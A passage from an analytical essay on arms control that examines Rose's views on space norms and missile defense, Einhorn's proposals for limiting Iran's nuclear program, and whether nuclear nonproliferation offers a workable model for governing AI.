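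In April 2022 the United States pledged to forgo such tests, and that December the General Assembly called on all countries to make the same commitment, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. By the standard Rose used in 2018, a norm that both countries reject should count as a failure. Yet in 2025 he urged the Trump administration to build on this one. That makes sense if its purpose is to define bad behavior, because any government that now conducts such a test does so against the stated wishes of most countries.

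It is harder to tell whether the pledge prevents tests, because they are rare. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile this century: China in 2007, the United States in 2008, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. A few years without a test are therefore weak evidence that the pledge works.

### The charge that norms protected American freedom of action

Bower and Lantis, scholars of international relations, examined hundreds of official documents from 2000 onward. They conclude that Washington took up voluntary measures largely to draw support away from a binding treaty. They call this a "defensive concession," a modest limit that a government offers to avoid a bigger one. The 2022 pledge fits the description, because the United States had not carried out such a test since 2008 and gave up very little.

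They think the dispute is really about missile defense. Russia and China feared that the United States would put interceptors in orbit to shoot down their missiles, so they wrote a treaty that would have banned such interceptors. The United States saw the treaty as an attempt to constrain its missile defenses. Voluntary rules on debris and notifications did not restrict those defenses.

Rose writes that binding agreements are extremely hard to negotiate and ratify, and that space is changing too fast to wait for them. By that reasoning, a modest rule that rivals accept is more useful than an ambitious treaty that never takes effect. The Obama administration did not rule out arms control in space, but it wanted any agreement to be fair, verifiable and good for the security of the United States and its allies.

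The reply is convincing about the Russian-Chinese draft, which had real flaws whatever Washington's motives, but less convincing about anti-satellite tests. A ban on destroying satellites with missiles is easy to define, and anyone with good radar can see the debris, so the usual U.S. objections do not apply. Washington could have proposed a treaty but chose a pledge, perhaps because 67 Senate votes are hard to get, or perhaps because it wanted to keep its options open.

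The voting record also weakens Rose's claim that the Bush, Obama and Trump administrations were broadly consistent in supporting norms. Bower and Lantis traced U.S. votes on an annual UN resolution about voluntary transparency measures in space. The United States voted no from 2005 to 2008, abstained for two years, voted yes from 2011 to 2017 and returned to no from 2018 to 2020. The Trump administration said it still favored such measures and objected only to linking them to a treaty. Even so, it is hard for other countries to rely on a policy that changes with elections.

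When Bower and Lantis wrote in 2023, the United States had no public plans for interceptors in space, but Golden Dome now includes them. The fear behind the draft treaty was therefore better founded than it looked at the time. The United States refused in 2008 to give up the freedom to put such interceptors in space, and it is now using that freedom.

### Missile defense and the turn on China

Rose is wary of space-based interceptors. As an assistant secretary of state, he said of China's missile defense program that a comprehensive defense against another great nuclear power would be "expensive and ultimately unsuccessful," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Missile Defense, or Space Offense?* The same reasoning applies to Golden Dome. In *Nine steps to make Golden Dome a true success*, Rose (2025) wants U.S. homeland defenses to focus on limited threats and nuclear forces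 to deter Russia and China. He would continue research on space-based interceptors but deploy them only after a rigorous study of their feasibility, cost, political effects and debris.

Otherwise he supports a good deal of missile defense. He wants more Patriot and SM-3 interceptors, which the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have depleted, along with better sensors and a new interceptor for the U.S. homeland. In 2003 and 2004 he worked with Denmark and Greenland's government on upgrading the early-warning radar at Thule, which U.S. homeland defense still needs. He drew on that experience in *Trump Is Right About Greenland — Wrong About How to Secure It*, which Just Security published on January 13, 2026. A 1951 agreement already gives American forces broad freedom to operate on the island, and he would update it with Denmark instead of threatening annexation.

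One of his Golden Dome proposals is in tension with his interest in norms. He wants U.S. Cyber Command to prepare to disable missiles before launch, including by sabotaging their control systems, particularly in North Korea and Iran. Russia and China would notice that the same methods might work against them. In a joint statement in May 2025, they had already accused Washington of seeking a first-strike capability, as Liang (2025) reported in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*.

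Rose's view of how to deal with China has changed more. In 2018 he mostly advised talking. He pointed to a direct link that the two countries set up in 2015 so that the U.S. military could quickly warn China of possible collisions in orbit. Earlier warnings had gone through the Chinese foreign ministry. He also cited the first U.S.-China space security talks, in 2016, and criticized the Trump administration for being slow to resume them.

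By 2025, Rose wrote in *The Future of Arms Control*, also for Just Security, that the old arms control framework was "no longer fit for purpose." In *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, published there after New START expired in 2026, he writes that every U.S. administration since Clinton's has tried and failed to engage China on nuclear arms control, and that Beijing may negotiate only when other countries' deployments put it at a real disadvantage. He concludes, with regret, that the United States may first have to expand some of its forces.

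Rose cites as a precedent the 1987 treaty that eliminated U.S. and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which followed NATO's deployment of its own missiles in response to Soviet ones. But in the same article he credits the major agreements of that period to the end of the Cold War, arguing that treaties follow geopolitics rather than override it. If that is right, NATO's missiles were at most part of the cause, and a U.S. buildup without a similar political change might only produce a larger Chinese buildup.

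The article also shows that the present situation is less unusual than is commonly claimed, including by Kroenig and Marine. The first U.S.-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, were to last five years. The two governments signed a successor in 1979 that never entered into force, though both largely observed it until 1986. The next binding limits on those forces took effect in 1994. Rose supported New START and its extension, so he does not dismiss treaties, but for the future he recommends risk reduction, transparency, crisis communication and "selective constraints," similar to what he recommended for space in 2018.

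He still firmly defends some existing norms. When President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis," Rose answered with *Trump’s Nuclear Testing Remark Was a Signal — Not a Strategy*. U.S. weapons laboratories now rely on computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and they are developing a new warhead, the W93, without a test. Rose argues that an American test would almost certainly lead Russia and China to follow. The five major nuclear powers have observed the norm against testing for nearly 30 years, even though no test ban treaty is in force. Unlike many norms, it requires the United States to give up little, and a global monitoring network can detect violations.

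### AI and the promise on nuclear launch

Rose's writing on AI is mostly about using it. His Golden Dome article recommends "autonomous AI interceptors," along with lasers and microwave weapons, as a cheap defense against drones and swarms, with deployment by fiscal year 2028. In September 2025, he wrote about the part of AUKUS that covers shared advanced technology in the Lowy Institute's *Beyond submarines*, which calls for Australia, Britain and the United States to give urgent priority to autonomous systems for sea and air. Neither recommendation includes a norm for how such weapons should behave.

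In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to a voluntary norm of this kind, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings says its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security helped prepare for the agreement. The talks were private, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they contributed.

The statement has the form Rose favors for space, since it is short, has no legal force and involves two major powers. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are unlikely to hand a computer their most important decision anyway. The known exception is Russia's Perimeter, a Soviet-built system apparently designed to launch the remaining arsenal automatically if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes and contact with the general staff was lost. Ford believes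 it is still in service, and Russia was not a party to the statement.

The statement only partly serves the purposes Rose gives for norms. It names one kind of bad behavior but does not say how much a human must do to be in control. Ford worries that leaders under extreme time pressure could come to approve whatever a machine recommends. A human would still formally decide, so nobody would have broken the promise. Nobody outside the room would know, whereas other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite.

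A U.S. president warned of an incoming attack may have only minutes and a short list of prepared options. Ford thinks a well-designed AI system could help the president spare some targets or understand the likely civilian deaths. A norm that banned all AI advice might therefore make a bad decision more likely.

He is more concerned about AI in conventional war. An AI system built to win quickly might target an enemy command center that also controls nuclear weapons. The attacker might intend only a conventional strike, but the other side could conclude that it was about to lose its nuclear forces and had to use them. The Biden-Xi statement does not cover this case, because humans would still decide on the nuclear response. A rule closer to Rose's space norms would put nuclear command centers off limits to conventional attack, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Both sides could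 see a violation, but only after the strike.

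## Robert Einhorn on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

Einhorn writes about countries that might want nuclear weapons and how to get their governments to decide against a bomb or at least wait, while Pifer and Rose write mostly about countries that already have the weapons they discuss. In a March 2019 talk, covered by the student newspaper The Justice in *Expert discusses views on Iran nuclear capability* (2019), Einhorn said the United States should try to get Iran to "defer the decision far into the future" in the hope that it would lose interest. He also said Washington would certainly respond with force to clear evidence of an Iranian bomb.

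### The treaty and its gap

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promised to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

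Leaders in the 1960s expected 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states, but there are nine. In *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, Dumbacher credits the treaty, export controls and national laws for the lower number. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and South Korea probably helped too, since a protected country has less need for its own bomb. These promises help only as much as allies trust them, and Dumbacher notes growing public support for nuclear weapons in Poland and South Korea.

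The treaty does not forbid uranium enrichment, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriching it to 4 percent for a power reactor takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work for a bomb without breaking any rule.

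Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from the centrifuges and uranium it already has. Building the bomb itself would take more time.

### What the 2015 agreement limited

In the JCPOA, Iran accepted limits in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the five NPT nuclear powers, Germany and the European Union. Most of the limits took effect in January 2016.

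| Main limit | Expiry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,060 basic centrifuges enriching uranium, all at Natanz | 2026 | Slow production |
| No enrichment above 3.67 percent | 2031 | Keep uranium at reactor grade |
| No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | 2031 | Leave too little to turn into a bomb quickly |
| No enrichment at Fordow | 2031 | Keep centrifuges out of a plant inside a mountain |
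| No extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | 2031 | Block the other route to a bomb |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 2036 | Catch parts going to a secret plant |
| Monitoring of uranium mines and mills | 2041 | Catch uranium going to a secret plant |

Iran shipped 97 percent of its enriched uranium to Russia, according to Bunn (2026) in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*. Iran's breakout time rose from two or three months to about a year.

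Critics objected most to the expiry dates. Before the negotiators reached their final deal, Einhorn said in a talk at an Israeli research institute that no negotiated solution would be ideal, but that strict limits with rigorous monitoring would be much better than using force or trying to bring down the regime.

### Why maximum pressure would fall short

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored U.S. sanctions, hoping that "maximum pressure" would win a broader deal. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, set out 12 demands, including an end to all enrichment and to Iran's support for armed groups abroad.

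In *Constraining Iran's Future Nuclear Capabilities*, Einhorn and Nephew (2019) predicted that the campaign would damage Iran's economy without winning these concessions. Iran had decades of practice evading sanctions, including by smuggling oil, and its leaders could blame hardship on American bullying. Washington needed help from European governments, Russia and China to isolate Iran, but they opposed the campaign. Many observers also thought the real aim was to topple the Iranian government. If so, Iran's leaders would have little reason to believe that concessions would end the pressure.

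They were right about Iran's response. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. But diplomacy did not do well either. Nephew (2025) acknowledges in *Is a Good Iran Deal Possible?* that the Biden administration tried for four years to negotiate a replacement and failed.

Einhorn and Nephew wanted more than a return to the JCPOA, because its main limits would soon expire. They proposed enrichment limits lasting at least 15 years from the start of a new deal, and special monitoring for five years after that. The ban on extracting plutonium and Iran's acceptance of the IAEA's stronger inspection rules would be permanent. Inspectors would get into suspicious sites faster. In exchange, Iran would receive more than it had in 2015, including some access to American consumer goods and to transactions in dollars.

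Their most original argument is that a breakout time of six months would be enough. They think negotiators chose 12 months largely because it was achievable and easy to explain to Congress and the public. Inspectors would detect cheating at a declared plant within two weeks, and the United States could launch a military strike within weeks or even days of concluding that Iran was racing to build a bomb. Washington could therefore make some concessions on centrifuge numbers and use its leverage on finding secret plants, which many experts consider the more likely route to an Iranian bomb.

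A secret program needs uranium, centrifuges and processing sites, and inspectors might discover any of these. That was a good argument in 2019, when Iran had only low-enriched uranium. Iran has since accumulated about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which Dumbacher estimates is enough for roughly twelve weapons. Nearly all the enrichment work is done, and a small hidden plant could complete the rest without mines or mills, so inspectors would first have to account for that stock.

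Sanctions and export controls have a supporting role in the plan. Export controls slowed Iran, but its buyers found gaps in them and its engineers learned to make key equipment at home. Einhorn and Nephew also wanted Washington to credibly disavow regime change. A government that expects an invasion has a clear reason to want a bomb, and this would serve as a limited security guarantee.

The plan depended on Russia and China, which had helped achieve the JCPOA. Einhorn and Nephew urged Washington to set aside its other disputes with the two countries and work with them on their shared interest in preventing an Iranian bomb. If Iran abandoned the limits, Einhorn and Nephew wanted to use the JCPOA's "snap-back" procedure, which restores earlier UN sanctions, but they warned that Iran's friends might not enforce the sanctions strictly. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August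 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions that returned a month later.

### Missiles on a separate track

Einhorn and Nephew favor negotiating over Iran's nuclear program separately, so that a dispute about missiles or militias could not block a nuclear agreement. They acknowledge that this has a drawback, since Israel and the Gulf states opposed the JCPOA mainly because they thought Washington was neglecting those other threats.

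Einhorn and Van Diepen (2019), in *Constraining Iran's Missile Capabilities*, did not expect missile talks anytime soon. Iran has a weak air force and relies on missiles instead of bombers, and its government believes it has no legal obligation to limit them. For the near term, they recommended stricter trade controls, sanctions on foreign suppliers, missile defenses, and better ways to strike Iranian launchers.

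They then judged possible agreements by how much each would reduce the threat, whether outsiders could monitor it and whether Iran might accept it. The two that did best both restrict launches, which other countries can easily observe. One would ban launching rockets with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers, a limit Iran already claimed for itself. The other would restrict launches with multiple warheads and launches of nuclear-capable rockets from aircraft or at sea. Rose's space norms similarly restrict acts that leave visible debris.

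Iran might accept these limits because it would give up little, but for the same reason they would not do much to protect its neighbors. In the 2026 war, Iran hit American bases in the region and energy facilities, and struck near Israel's Dimona nuclear site, according to Arab Center Washington DC's *Iran's Nuclear Leverage Survives the War*. All of these targets are within 2,000 kilometers of Iran.

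### Two wars and an interim deal

U.S. and Iranian negotiators held five rounds of talks in 2025 and planned to meet again on June 15. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* recounts that Israel attacked Iran two days before that meeting. The United States then bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Before the attack, Iran's breakout time was about a week.

Talks resumed, and in early 2026 Iran made an offer that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* describes as flexible in parts but not restrictive enough. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed on April 8, and on June 17 Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks. By July 30, JINSA's *Iran Baseline Report* (2026) was calling the deal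 "now-defunct." Nuclear diplomacy had been stalled for weeks when Cortright's *Getting Nuclear Diplomacy with Iran Back on Track* (2026) described continued war and failed attempts to reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

The strikes did heavy damage but left the enriched uranium. They also made it harder to know what Iran has, because inspectors have been shut out of the main nuclear sites since before the June 2025 war. Without knowing how many centrifuges survive or where the uranium is, outsiders can't calculate a breakout time with any confidence. Even the Hoover Institution's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* (2026), which advocates a stricter deal than the 2015 one, finds that the two campaigns brought no lasting solution because Iran could rebuild quickly.

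JINSA, a hawkish Washington research group, criticizes both American diplomacy and American bombing for concentrating on known enrichment sites. Trump said in April 2026 that Iran had tried to rebuild its program at a completely different location. Einhorn and Nephew shared the concern about secret sites, but they called for more inspectors. Bombing can destroy a hidden plant only after someone finds it, and inspections are one of the best ways to do that.

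Other critics think Washington stopped pressing too soon. According to The Jerusalem Report's *Washington held an unprecedented upper hand over Iran* (2026), Iran's oil exports had fallen to zero by early June and its position had never been weaker, yet the memorandum offered it sweeping concessions. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* objects that Iran could dilute its uranium at home instead of exporting it, and might keep a large stock of low-enriched uranium. These criticisms of the terms are fair, but Iran had by then endured far more pressure than Einhorn and Nephew considered in 2019 and still had not accepted the full list of demands. More months of blockade might have changed that, or might have convinced Iran's new leaders that only a bomb would protect them.

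Acton (2026) argues in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* that the main fault was vagueness. Iran agreed in 2003 to suspend "all uranium enrichment," but the two sides then disagreed about which activities that covered. Acton would accept looser limits if they were precise. The June memorandum led to a similar dispute within a week. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the head of the IAEA said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal.

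### How much enrichment to allow

Hecker and Milani (2025), in *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal*, argue that Iran needs to enrich uranium only if it wants to keep the option of building a bomb. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactors at Bushehr, so the civilian case for a large enrichment program is weak. Einhorn and Nephew did not dispute that zero enrichment would be safest, but they thought Iran would never agree to it, since the major powers had failed to get it even when united.

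In *The Path to a Good-Enough Iran Deal*, an essay from about September 2025, Vandenbroeck suggests a compromise. The essay does not carry Einhorn's name, but its argument is so close to his that Einhorn may have written the original. Iran could enrich only as much uranium as its existing reactors need, which at present means little more than fuel for a research reactor. It would enrich at one plant above ground, close Natanz and Fordow, and give up all uranium enriched above 5 percent. It would also promptly convert the rest from gas to powder, which cannot go straight back into a centrifuge. Breakout time would grow from a week to several months.

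The proposal is based on Iran's claim that its nuclear program is peaceful, so Tehran would find it awkward to refuse. Politics in Washington is a bigger obstacle, because the essay calls for a treaty, lasting perhaps 25 to 30 years, that two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve. In 2019 Einhorn and Nephew thought that threshold was too high for any agreement on Iran and preferred a simple majority in both houses.

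The essay also reports that Iran wanted a guarantee that it would not be attacked during negotiations, and that Washington refused. The February 2026 attack has made that demand harder to dismiss. Bunn thinks the wars may have ruined the chances of an effective deal for years.

### The nuclear model and AI

Einhorn's Iran proposals do not deal with AI. Others have compared controlling AI to controlling nuclear technology, including OpenAI's leaders, who have called for an international agency on the scale of the IAEA.

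Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, consider this a mistake. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and for now Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Finished models are also easy to copy.

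They also point out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. Nonproliferation policy can therefore focus on a clear threshold, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI policy.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Hatz found that many of them borrow concepts such as deterrence or treat nuclear failures as warnings, rather than proposing to copy nuclear institutions. One such failure was the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. Hatz's finding is evidence against the claim that the comparison is useless, but it doesn't show that nonproliferation would work for AI.

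Researchers whom Hatz discusses reply more directly. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips offer a point of control that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Baker thinks that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Smuggling alone does not refute this, since Iran's buyers also got around nuclear export controls, and those controls still delayed its program. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can slow the spread and doubt only that they can stop it.

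The comparison has a more serious problem with breakout time, the time a country needs to make enough material for a bomb. With a fixed number of centrifuges and a fixed stock of uranium, that time stays about the same from year to year. Suppose an agreement left a country enough chips to train a prohibited AI system in 100 days. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, the same chips could do it in 50 days a year later and in 25 the year after that. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit on chips or accept less warning each year, even if every country complied. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

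Counting a country's chips would not show how it uses them. To learn that, an inspector would need to see what the chips were computing, which companies and armed forces would want to keep secret. Before any such inspection, permitted and prohibited systems would have to be made easier to tell apart, and Hatz cites work by Hickey on doing this.

It is also unclear what countries would get for abstaining. The NPT offered them nuclear energy, but AI is useful across the whole economy, so countries could lose far more by giving up the most capable systems than by giving up enrichment. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace," another proposal in Hatz's review, would have the leading countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that refuse to join. Countries could then use powerful AI without building it, as many now buy reactor fuel without enriching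 uranium.

Iran has had that option for years at Bushehr and has still insisted on enriching uranium, partly because it does not trust foreign suppliers. A government that runs its hospitals and tax offices on another country's AI would have similar reasons to worry. It would also remember that Iran accepted limits in 2015 in exchange for economic benefits, and that the United States withdrew those benefits three years later.
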